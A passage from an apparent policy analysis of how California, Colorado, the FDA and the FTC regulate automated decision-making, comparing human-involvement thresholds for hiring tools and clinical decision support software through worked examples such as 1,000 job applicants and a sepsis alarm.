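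How closely the recruiter has to look therefore matters. In Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, the campaign group TechEquity cites a news report that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim and denied more than 300,000. At that speed, a recruiter could review the 950 unread files in 19 minutes. At two minutes a file, it would take almost 32 hours. A 19-minute review should fail the three-part test, but the agency would have to find out about it and prove it.

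The 950 applicants would get little protection even if the rules clearly covered them. The employer would have to tell them about the tool in advance and, if they asked, explain its logic and their outcome, though it could withhold trade secrets. As Willkie explains, it would not have to let them opt out if it offered an appeal to a person who could overturn the decision. The rules also have another exception for hiring. If one in 20 of the 950 appealed, the recruiter would have about 48 more files to read. Without the notice that the agency deleted, rejected applicants would have to remember what they were told before they applied.

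Enforcement could be tougher than in New York. The agency can investigate on its own initiative, and Proposition 24 allowed fines of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional, before adjustments for inflation. If each of the 950 counted as a violation, the employer could owe about $2.4 million.

### What did the voters enact?

Critics say the agency gave up protections that voters had approved. Under the measure, courts and officials should interpret its provisions liberally, and its purposes all concern giving people more control. In the official ballot arguments, published by the California Secretary of State, supporters asked voters to make the state's privacy laws "stronger". Consumer Watchdog fears that companies will now keep humans involved in decisions "in name only" to avoid the rules.

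The words "including profiling" are probably the critics' best evidence. An employer can profile somebody without deciding anything, for example by predicting which employees are likely to resign. The agency told a commenter that the statute treats profiling as part of automated decisionmaking technology (CPPA replies to the final comments). Yet under the final rules people can opt out of a profile only if a business uses it to make a significant decision with no human involved, so it is hard to see what the voters' two words now add.

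The agency's defenders have a good case on the threshold, but a weaker one on profiling. "Automated decisionmaking" naturally describes decisions that software makes by itself, as the commenter who cited European usage had argued. The voters asked for rules "governing" opt-outs, which need not mean an opt-out from every use. They also asked the agency to consider the effects on business and to make its rules compatible with other jurisdictions' laws where that would advance privacy and compliance. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* finds the final threshold closer to the GDPR, but narrower than Colorado's existing privacy law, which also covers decisions that involve a human.

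The defenders can add that the 2023 text was only a draft. Every page was marked as subject to change, and the agency never enforced it. Critics who measure the retreat from that draft are comparing the final rule with what the staff once hoped for, which may have been more or less than what voters wanted. Mactaggart's view that the drafts went too far is some evidence of what the measure's sponsors intended, but voters approved the measure's text, most of them presumably without consulting a sponsor about its meaning.

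Millions of people voted on a measure that covered subjects from data breaches to board members' pay, and it seems very unlikely that they shared a view on a recruiter who reads 50 files. The agency therefore chose the threshold from a range the voters had left open, which is hard to call drift. The case for drift is stronger on profiling, because the measure mentioned it and the agency kept very little of it in the rules.

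### Capture or politics

Some of the evidence needed to prove capture exists. Policy moved towards what industry had asked for in writing. The Chamber asked for a threshold of "without human involvement", and the final rules use those words. But the phrase is common in privacy law, so the match does not show that anybody copied it.

On the day of the vote, CalChamber (2025) said the rules would cause "significant harm" to the economy and that the board had ignored the governor and some two dozen legislators. Its objection is only weak evidence against capture, since a lobby has good reason to keep complaining after winning most of what it asked for. Consumer Watchdog noticed that many industry groups spoke in favour of the cuts at the same meeting. But a fully captured agency is unlikely to have written a three-part test that rules out rubber-stamping.

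Nobody has shown that industry caused the change, and several other explanations fit. The governor appoints two of the five members and wanted narrower rules. Mactaggart had doubts about the law and worried about lawsuits. Le's departure removed an opponent, although one vote could not have reversed the 5–0 result. Records of the governor's year of contacts with agency staff, and an account of who wanted Le gone and why, would help separate these explanations. Evidence that lobbyists chose board members or dictated the text would make the charge of capture much stronger.

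On the public evidence, political pressure explains more than regulatory capture does. Proposition 24 prevented legislators from weakening the law by statute, but it left politicians in control of who sits on the board. At the final vote, Mactaggart reminded colleagues that "nothing is written in stone", according to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*. A future governor could use the same appointment power to restore the broader threshold, again without voter approval.

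## Colorado's repealed AI law and its replacement

Colorado's legislators narrowed their AI law themselves, whereas in California a regulator narrowed its own drafts under pressure from politicians. In May 2024 Colorado's legislators passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first US state law of its kind, to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Two years later, before anyone had enforced it, they repealed it, replaced it with a lighter act, and ordered the attorney general to write rules for the new act.

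### The law that nobody enforced

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In a special session in August 2025, they postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. Several task forces worked on a replacement. The last, which the governor convened, met for six months to balance the interests of businesses and consumers, according to Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

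The federal government was also trying to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which singled out Colorado's act. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depends on the courts and on how much states fear losing the money.

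xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, sued to block the act, and the Justice Department intervened against the state. In April 2026 the court temporarily barred the attorney general, Phil Weiser, from enforcing it. Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. The repeal itself takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so on paper the old duties seem to have applied from 30 June, with nobody allowed to enforce them.

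The lawsuit is still delaying enforcement of the new act. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask for an injunction, and that the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The rules were ready on 19 November, which puts xAI's deadline at about 17 December. Applicants can't sue under the act, so while the attorney general has to wait, firms can ignore the act's duties without legal consequences.

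Federal pressure probably did not start Colorado's retreat from the act. Legislators had postponed the act months before the executive order, and the governor's last task force seems to have begun work shortly before the order. The lawsuit may have made repeal more attractive, but nobody has shown that it changed any votes.

### What changed between the two acts

Both acts impose duties on developers, the firms that build or sell a tool, and on deployers, the firms that use it on people. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) calls the new framework "decidedly narrower" and lists the duty of care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments (written studies of the harm a system might do) among the requirements legislators dropped. Legislators also dropped the duty to report risks of discrimination to the attorney general, according to Mondaq's *Colorado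 Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk-management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Reports of risks to the attorney general | Required | Not required |
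| Information from developers to deployers | Required | Required |
| Notice before using the tool | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a rejection | Principal reasons, the tool's contribution, and the data used | The decision and the tool's role, within 30 days; details of the data on request |
| Human review after a rejection | Where technically feasible | Where "commercially reasonable" |
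| Human-involvement threshold | The tool is a "substantial factor" | The tool "materially influences" the decision |
| Attorney general's rules | Optional | Compulsory on rejection notices and human review; optional on the threshold and everything else |

Legislators cut what firms must do but, as the last row shows, gave the attorney general more to define, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. They also specified the tools for clarifying "materially influence": presumptions, illustrative examples and objective indicators. California's voters gave their agency much less guidance.

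The new act may contain a drafting mistake. It lists the provisions that took effect as soon as the governor signed, including the orders to write rules on notices and human review. The list omits subsection 5 of the enforcement section, which permits the attorney general to clarify "materially influence", but includes subsection 6, although that only concerns adding parties to lawsuits. Read literally, the act gives the attorney general no specific power over the threshold until January.

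The Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, also relied on a general power to make consumer protection rules and on the rulemaking clause of the 2024 act, both cited in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). It was using a power from the old law to write rules for the law that replaced it. A challenger might raise this in court, but the general power is probably enough, and the rules take effect on the same day as the missing power.

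### Two meanings of "materially influence"

The statute calls a factor that is more than trivial "non-de minimis". That phrase already appears in the framework of the governor's task force, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026), so people from outside the legislature had considered it before the vote.

The argument over the phrase continued in July 2026, when a technology industry group, CCIA (2026), asked the department to tighten the threshold by rule, pointing to California's narrower test. It also asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act if a person keeps full authority over the decision. Three consumer groups, in EPIC's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026), welcomed the department's use of its rulemaking power.

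On 11 August the department published two standards and asked the public which to adopt. Both presume that a score, ranking or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the decision was consistent with it and either the decision-maker reviewed it or it screened what the decision-maker saw. The standards differ in how a firm can rebut this presumption.

Under Standard 1, a factor is trivial if its impact is only "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and an output can have more than a trivial impact even if other factors mattered more. To establish that a score was trivial, a firm could show that the decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing it, never looked at it, or went against it. The firm could also show that something else determined the decision, such as a documented cut-off for school grades.

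Standard 2 treats any factor that is not "substantial" as trivial. A firm could rebut the presumption by showing that someone with the necessary knowledge and authority independently reviewed substantial other information, and that this information supported the outcome. This is close to California's test for human involvement, except that California does not start with a presumption against the firm.

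Standard 2 would have brought back the word "substantial" by rule, just after legislators had replaced "substantial factor" with "non-de minimis factor". It would also have given the word a narrower meaning than it had in the 2024 act, which defined "substantial factor" broadly to include a factor that assisted in a decision and was capable of altering it. Standard 1 is closer to the ordinary meaning of "non-de minimis factor".

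The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), told employers that the choice would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools. The department had received more than 60 comments by 4 September. On 6 October it published an interim draft, which Mondaq (2026) describes. The draft kept the presumption and accepted both kinds of evidence, so a firm could show either that the decision-maker had not consulted the score or that they had independently analysed substantial evidence. The department would also consider whether the firm had instructed its staff to treat the tool as authoritative, and whether the tool processed data that no person could reasonably review.

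The draft's examples tended to support the broad reading. In one, a tool scores candidates for promotion, and a manager interviews all of them and reads their files. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that the department would still presume the score influenced the decision.

At the hearing on 26 October, business groups complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC testified for stronger rules. The department adopted the rules on 19 November, and they become final 20 days after publication, as National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) explains.

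Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) lists three ways a tool may materially influence a decision under the adopted rules: the decision-maker may review its output, the output may filter or organise what the decision-maker considers, or the firm may use it to decide without meaningful human involvement. The third covers the clearest case of automation, which the August text arguably left outside its presumption, though not outside the statute. That presumption depended on what a decision-maker saw, and when software rejected people entirely by itself, there was no decision-maker.

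### One thousand applicants in Colorado

Suppose again that a tool scores 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 50 files and invites ten people. All the versions very probably cover the 950 applicants whose files nobody read. Their low scores kept their files from the recruiter, and their rejections match those scores, so the employer can hardly claim that anyone judged the files independently.

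The 40 applicants whose applications the recruiter read and rejected are a harder case, because the tool ranked them highly and their rejections arguably conflict with its output. If they do, the August presumption does not apply, and the attorney general would have to prove that the score affected the result. An applicant in 48th place might argue that a low place within the top 50 counted against them.

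The standards diverge more if the recruiter reads all 1,000 files, each with its score at the top, and nearly always follows the score.

| Version | Nobody reads 950 of the files | Recruiter reads every file but usually follows the score |
|---|---|---|
| Statute alone | Attorney general must prove that the score was more than trivial and affected the outcome, which is easy here | Attorney general must prove the same, which is harder because the file might have led to the same result |
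| August, Standard 1 | Presumption applies; employer has almost no answer | Presumption applies; employer must show that the score was trivial or that the recruiter ignored it |
| August, Standard 2 | Presumption applies; employer has almost no answer | Presumption applies; employer can answer it with a genuine review by a qualified recruiter |
| October draft | Presumption applies; employer has almost no answer | Presumption applies; employer can use either kind of evidence, and its own instructions to staff may count against it |
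| Adopted rules | Covered, because the score narrowed what the recruiter read | Probably covered, because the recruiter reviewed the score |

Under Standard 1, the employer's best defence would be to hide the score until the recruiter has written down a view. Under Standard 2, the employer could leave the score at the top of the page, as long as the recruiter then spent enough time on the file. Seeing the score first may well influence how the recruiter reads everything else, and Standard 2 would largely fail to address this. With the same tool and the same recruiter, almost 1,000 people could gain or lose their rights depending on which standard the department chose.

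The adopted rules seem to take the broader approach. Barnes & Thornburg warns that if an employer ranks several hundred applicants and mainly interviews those with the highest scores, the ranking may count as material influence even though a manager makes the final choice. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls California's and Colorado's thresholds "vastly different".

Coverage brings fairly modest rights. In the original example, the employer would owe each of the 950 people a written explanation within 30 days, a way to correct wrong data and, if they asked, a human review. The employer could refuse a review that was not commercially reasonable, but the National Law Review reports that the employer would need specific evidence to do so. It would not have to test the tool for discrimination, which the 2024 act would in effect have required.

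### Do the rules go beyond the statute?

Fisher Phillips wrote that the August proposal went "well beyond the statute". The US Chamber of Commerce still thought so in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) acknowledged constructive changes but asked the department to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard.

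This is a weak argument about power, because legislators expressly allowed presumptions. The Chamber has a better argument about accuracy. The statute requires the output to affect the outcome, but a decision can match a score without depending on it. Suppose a tool recommends 100 of 1,000 applicants. A recruiter glances at the recommendations, ignores them, and picks 100 people for unrelated reasons. By chance alone, about 810 of the recruiter's 900 rejections would match the tool's. The presumption would cover all 810, even though the tool influenced none of them.

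The department's defenders can reply that the employer knows how its recruiter worked and the attorney general doesn't, so it makes sense to ask the employer, which has the records, to explain. An employer that ignored its tool can try to prove it, but it is not easy to prove that somebody ignored a number on the screen.

The rules on rejection notices are a better test of whether the department went too far. The 2024 act required firms to give the "principal reason or reasons" for a rejection. Legislators dropped this requirement from the 2026 act, which requires only a description of the decision and of the tool's role. The department's August draft, the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore the requirement and make firms state the reasons specifically. A firm could cite "credit score and length of employment"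 but not "internal standards or policies." If a score was one of the reasons, the firm would also have to disclose it. In the draft's example, a tenant learns that a risk score of 82 out of 100 led to a higher deposit.

Critics can argue that the department restored a duty three months after legislators removed it. The act's list of what the rules on notices may include gives them some support, because it mentions types and sources of data and ways to describe the tool's role, but not reasons or scores.

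But legislators also recorded their intent that the details of these notices be "further clarified through rule-making", so that people receive "meaningful and understandable information". The act required the attorney general to write rules, as the law firm Seyfarth notes. An explanation without any reasons would arguably not be meaningful. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' press release *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a supporter of the bill says that people denied a job or housing "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". That is close to a promise of reasons, but it is only one person's statement.

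The department partly backed down in its interim draft, which Mondaq reports dropped the separate requirement to give principal reasons but kept the phrase in several examples. The National Law Review still listed the reasons among the things a notice must contain. The two groups of lawyers disagreed about whether firms must give reasons, so the draft left the requirement unclear.

The department read at least one part of the act narrowly. The statute covers "essential government services and public benefits", but the department's October cover letter said the act does not apply to state and local governments, Mondaq reports. The act's definition of a deployer, "a person doing business in Colorado", partly supports this reading. But governments make most decisions about public benefits, so the reading excludes much of what that category would cover. If this reading departs from the text,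 business groups are unlikely to object.

### Repeal, drift and what a rule can restore

The repeal was not drift, because legislators changed the policy publicly by passing a new statute, and voters can hold them to account for it. This is true even though the effect on applicants may be larger than anything a regulator could have done quietly. No new coalition had taken over, either, since Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both acts and the same governor signed them.

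The repeal also means that the 2026 rules should be judged against the 2026 act, including the parts that legislators chose to leave open. Anyone who regrets the loss of impact assessments can fairly blame the legislature, but not an attorney general who doesn't require them.

The attorney general cannot restore all of the old act by rule. The new act contains no duty of care for a rule to "implement and clarify", so a rule that required one, or required impact assessments, would probably fail in court. The attorney general has more freedom where the act keeps a duty but describes it loosely. For example, developers must tell deployers about a tool's "known limitations". In August the department asked whether developers should also have to disclose any testing they had done, or state that they had done none. Such a rule would not require testing, but most developers would be reluctant to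 tell customers that they had done none, so the rule could recover part of the old act's effect without its central duty.

Legislators would have a good chance to stop a rule that went too far, because new rules in Colorado expire unless the legislature passes a bill to extend them. In the earlier example with several veto players, an agency was safe as long as one chamber liked its policy. In Colorado, one chamber could in principle end a rule by refusing to renew it, but legislators handle many rules in a single bill and may not want to fight over one.

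### An elected enforcer

Colorado's attorney general, who enforces the act, is directly elected, unlike the board of California's privacy agency. But few people choose an attorney general based on the candidates' views on hiring software, and the office also handles matters ranging from criminal appeals to water disputes. An attorney general looking for popular cases may prefer to pursue a fraud with obvious victims rather than a recruiter who relied on an algorithm's score.

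Legislators gave the office an extra $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post, or about two days a week. The department already has consumer protection lawyers, so it can do more than that money alone would allow, but the sum is still small for writing the rules, defending them and supervising employers, banks and landlords across the state.

The attorney general's office also reviews whether its own rules are lawful. State agencies normally ask the attorney general for a legal review of new rules. Moore & Van Allen reports that the Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, requested a formal opinion after adopting these rules. Any outside check will have to come from the legislature or the courts.

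Attorney General Weiser has served the two terms that Colorado allows, and his successor takes office in January 2027, within two weeks of the act's start. When firms asked for more time, the department said only that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted. The Chamber objected that this did not bind future enforcement decisions, and asked for at least a year's delay or a written policy in the rules. It had a point, since the next attorney general will decide whom to pursue and did not make that promise.

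A later attorney general who wanted a narrower threshold would need another rulemaking to change the text, but could instead bring no cases. Legislators required the attorney general to report each January, from 2028, on how many cases the office has filed and how many firms it has given time to fix a violation. These reports would at least reveal an office that was doing nothing. However, legislators put the requirement in the same subsection as the 60-day cure period, and that subsection expires on 1 January 2030, so only two reports are due.

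## The US Food and Drug Administration and software that advises doctors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has interpreted the same statutory text in four different ways since 2017, and its interpretation affects which software products companies may sell without its permission. The readings have changed even though Congress gave the FDA a more precise text than Colorado's "materially influences" and the agency has far more staff to apply it. The FDA employs thousands of scientists, whereas Colorado's legislators funded about two days of staff time a week for their attorney general to oversee automated decisions. The FDA has also regulated medicines for more than a century and can keep a medical device off the market until its maker produces satisfactory evidence.

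### How software became a medical device

Congress gave FDA most of its powers over devices in 1976, with physical products such as pacemakers in mind. The statutory definition lists instruments, machines, implants and similar articles whose makers intend them to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Because the definition depends on a product's purpose, FDA applied it to software too, including programs that look for tumours in scans.

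Most devices that need FDA review go through clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest devices need approval, which requires direct evidence that they are safe and effective. The maker must then follow quality rules and report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused.

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed five categories of software from the definition of a medical device, as Covington's *Unpacking FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) explains. One of the five is software that supports doctors' decisions, such as a program that reminds them to order a blood test.

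### The four conditions

Decision-support software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four conditions that FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) draws from the Act:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or published guidelines.
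3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that advises patients directly therefore remains a device.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend them to "rely primarily" on it when deciding about a patient.

The fourth condition is the Cures Act's threshold for human involvement. The thresholds in the hiring laws mostly depend on what the human actually does, whereas this one depends on what the maker intends the software to make possible. So a doctor who accepts every recommendation without reading the reasons does not turn the software into a device. FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software*, an early commentary, pointed out that nobody knew what standard FDA would use to judge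 independent review or primary reliance.

Congress also let the health secretary bring a type of software back under regulation by formal order, after public comment, if the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### A sepsis alarm under four readings

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can destroy organs within hours. Suppose a hospital tool reads temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results from patients' records, alerts a doctor when a patient may have sepsis, and shows which measurements prompted the alert. A second, less urgent tool is used before a planned operation. It estimates the patient's risk of sepsis in the following 90 days and also shows the basis for its estimate.

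FDA's first draft, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), concentrated on the fourth condition, under which doctors had to be able to reach the same recommendation on their own from publicly available sources. An alarm that applied a published checklist would probably have escaped regulation. One that used hundreds of weights learned from past patients would probably have been regulated, even if the maker disclosed them all, because no doctor could redo the calculation. The draft gave no sepsis example and did not discuss urgency.

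FDA's second draft, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019), dropped the demand for public sources but borrowed an international framework that separates software that "informs" care from software that "drives" it. Software that identifies early signs of a disease drives care and therefore fails the third condition, so the alarm would have been a device. The planning tool is harder to place because the framework put predicting a patient's risk under "driving", yet FDA's examples exempted a tool that predicted heart problems after surgery, as long as the maker explained its logic and inputs.

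The 2022 final guidance abandoned that framework, a shift described in Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. FDA now read the third condition to exclude any software that gives a specific answer instead of a list of options, or that supports an urgent decision. A risk score counted as a specific answer, so both tools were devices. FDA listed a sepsis alarm among its examples. It based this reading on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, for which it cited one paper from a 2004 aerospace conference.

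In January 2026 the agency revised the guidance again. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) moves urgency from the third condition to the fourth, on the ground that a hurried doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. It drops the statement that a risk score is a specific answer. FDA also promises not to enforce the law against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This promise covers a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not if the tool predicts trouble in the next 24 hours.

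| Version | Alarm for sepsis now | Risk of sepsis in the 90 days after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 draft | Not a device if a doctor could reach the same answer from public sources | Same test |
| 2019 draft | Device | Unclear; probably not a device if the maker explains it |
| 2022 guidance | Device | Device |
| 2026 guidance | Device | FDA probably does not enforce |

The 2026 entry for the planning tool is based on the guidance's example of a tool that estimates complications 90 days after a lung transplant. Both tools could still fail the first condition if they read measurements too often. The FDA treats one blood pressure reading as medical information but hourly readings of pulse and oxygen as a "pattern". It acknowledges a continuum between the two but does not say how many readings a day make a pattern.

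Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 revision changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls it incremental, while Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift. The revision changes a great deal for makers of risk scores but nothing for the alarm, so both descriptions are fair.

The guidance may have mattered less than FDA's willingness to enforce it. In May 2026 Bayesian Health (2026) announced the first clearance of a continuous AI sepsis monitor and said that such tools had historically been outside FDA oversight. The company has an interest in making its rivals look unregulated, but HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports that several health systems had used the company's own tool since 2023, when, under FDA's guidance, sepsis alarms already counted as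 devices. Clearance is also a step toward Medicare payment, so a company may seek it even if nobody forces it to.

### Why guidance changes faster than rules

FDA needed two drafts and almost five years to produce its 2022 guidance. It issued the 2026 revision without seeking comments first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. FDA could skip that step because guidance, unlike a rule, needs no consultation. FDA issued a rule to align its formal device classifications with the Cures Act, but never issued one for the four conditions. An updated version of FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) cites the classification rule.

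The text of the revision shows the effects of this speed. FDA reissued it 23 days after releasing it, to delete leftover references to urgency under the third condition. The day after the original release, FDA had withdrawn its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, as Sheppard Mullin reports. The reissued document still lists that guidance among the agency's existing policies.

Issuing guidance quickly can help an agency correct a bad reading of the law or keep up with technology, which limits policy drift, but people lose the chance to object before the change. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Comments FDA's Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019) warned about potential harm to patients when FDA consulted on its second draft. In 2026 the center could comment only after the change, through FDA's web page for the guidance, and FDA did not have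 to reply. If FDA had made the change by rule, it would also have had to explain why it was treating risk scores differently than in 2022.

Firms also lose some certainty. Software that benefits from FDA's promise is still legally a device, and a new commissioner could withdraw the promise as quickly as this one made it.

### Software that changes after clearance

A company may want to retrain a sepsis alarm every few months, whereas a pacemaker is in its final form when it leaves the factory. Under the older rules, companies had to make a new submission to the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which discouraged useful updates as well as harmful ones.

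In December 2022 Congress authorised *predetermined change control plans*. In such a plan, a device's maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they carry. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make any change that fits the plan without another FDA review.

Suppose the plan for a sepsis alarm allows retraining on new hospitals' data, provided that the new version catches at least 80% of cases and wrongly flags at most 10% of other patients. A version that catches 83% and wrongly flags 9% can go live at once, but one that catches only 78% cannot. A version for children needs a new submission, because the plan covers only adults.

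This is delegation with a limit, much like the cap in the spatial model. The maker knows more about its software than FDA does, so FDA fixes the acceptable range and lets the maker choose within it. The choice of limit matters, because a plan that instead let each version catch one percentage point fewer cases than the last would allow ten updates to lower the share of cases the alarm catches from 80% to 70%. FDA also depends on the maker to run the tests honestly.

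Change plans apply only to software that FDA reviews. A company whose product meets the four conditions can change it overnight without a plan.

### What FDA's review tells patients

By 5 December 2025, the FDA had authorised 1,357 devices that use AI. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for each of them in a public register of clinical trials and a database of medical papers. *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that they found links to prospective trials for 34 devices, to peer-reviewed publications for 12, and to studies of deaths, illness or hospital readmissions for only three.

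The headline "3 tested" overstates what the study could show, because a search of public databases misses unpublished evidence that companies gave to the FDA and trials registered under another product name. The search still suggests that very few makers have publicly shown that their devices help patients. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reasonably concludes that authorisation and clinical validation establish different things.

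A sepsis alarm can be accurate in tests without helping patients. Bayesian Health puts the prevalence of sepsis among patients in acute care at 2 to 4%. Among 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have sepsis, an alarm that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients will produce 24 correct alerts and 97 false ones. Doctors may start to ignore it, and then it will save nobody. Johns Hopkins University says that the sepsis tool it developed, which the FDA cleared in May, reduced sepsis deaths by nearly 20%. Deaths are the right outcome to measure, though the figure comes from the tool's developer.

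### Did FDA go too far in 2022, or not far enough in 2026?

The 2022 guidance was unpopular, and McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, called its record for pushback "dismal". Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). During the 2019 consultation, a hospital trade group, FAH (2020), had reminded the agency that Congress wanted to prevent over-regulation.

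The critics are probably right about single recommendations. The Act exempts software that provides "recommendations", and the third condition doesn't require the software to offer more than one option. A doctor who tells a colleague to try a particular antibiotic has made a recommendation, even without listing the alternatives.

They have a weaker case on urgency, because a doctor with ten seconds to act can't independently review the software's advice. FDA was right in 2026 to move urgency to the fourth condition, which concerns independent review. But the agency may still be wrong about sepsis. HealthDay reports that the Johns Hopkins tool detects cases two to 48 hours earlier than traditional methods, which should often leave a doctor five minutes to check the chart.

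Critics can also point to the safeguard in the Act. If FDA thought some exempt software was dangerous, the health secretary could have used a formal order, with evidence and public comment, instead of a narrow interpretation. FDA's defenders can reply that the government will struggle to issue orders about products that makers don't have to report to it.

The opposite objection is that the 2026 guidance leaves patients unprotected, because the maker decides, at least at first, whether only one option is clinically appropriate. Suppose its software recommends a single antibiotic because it has ruled out all the others. A review by FDA would have added little if the software is right, but nobody outside the company has checked whether it is wrong, in which case FDA's promise should not apply.

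The doctor is supposed to catch such mistakes. In 2022, FDA warned that people may be more likely to over-rely on software that gives a single answer than on software that gives a list of options. The 2026 version still describes automation bias but omits that warning, and it cites no new evidence that doctors have become more sceptical. The objection is therefore serious, but clearance does not require proof of better outcomes, so patients mainly lose an outside check on accuracy and the maker's duty to report injuries.

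FDA's compromise is also legally odd. The agency still holds that software giving a specific answer fails the third condition, but promises not to act on that view in many cases. If its interpretation is right, the agency is declining to enforce the statute. Otherwise, the software was never a device and the promise is unnecessary. A court may eventually have to decide, but a company that benefits from the promise has little reason to sue.

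The timing of the 2026 revision fits coalitional drift. It came a year after a change of president, and the new commissioner, Marty Makary, presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation" (quoted in Gonzalez and Newberger). But on single recommendations, it brought policy closer to the statute's ordinary meaning. The stricter approach to urgent software first appeared in 2019, under President Trump, and remained in the final guidance under President Biden. If that approach departed from what Congress agreed, the agency's staff are a more likely source of the change than either president.

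## The US Federal Trade Commission and presidential control

Presidents have clearly mattered more at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, than at the FDA, where staff may have shaped guidance more than any president did. Congress has never passed a general statute telling the FTC to regulate algorithms, so the agency relies on an old ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In 2023 it used that ban against a company that had failed to check its software for errors and bias. In 2026 it proposed using the ban against companies that adjust their software to satisfy a state's discrimination law.

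### A general ban applied to software

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition, and in 1938 it added a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Both prohibitions are in section 5 of the FTC Act. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the commission originally issued cease-and-desist orders, which courts could enforce. It can now also write binding rules, sue firms and impose civil penalties.

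Legislators left section 5 of the FTC Act vague because they could not list every dishonest practice in advance. The FTC applied it to online privacy in the 1990s, then to data security and eventually to algorithms, mostly through settlements. Each binds one firm, but other firms' lawyers study it to learn what the FTC will tolerate. The FTC therefore made much of its policy on algorithms without rulemaking, and new commissioners can change it the same way.

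The FTC's test for deception comes from a 1983 policy statement, which Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* summarises. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the firm intended to mislead. The test works well against oversold products. In 2024, for example, the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias.

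The unfairness test also covers firms that promised nothing. Congress wrote it into the FTC Act in 1994, and it has three parts:

- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

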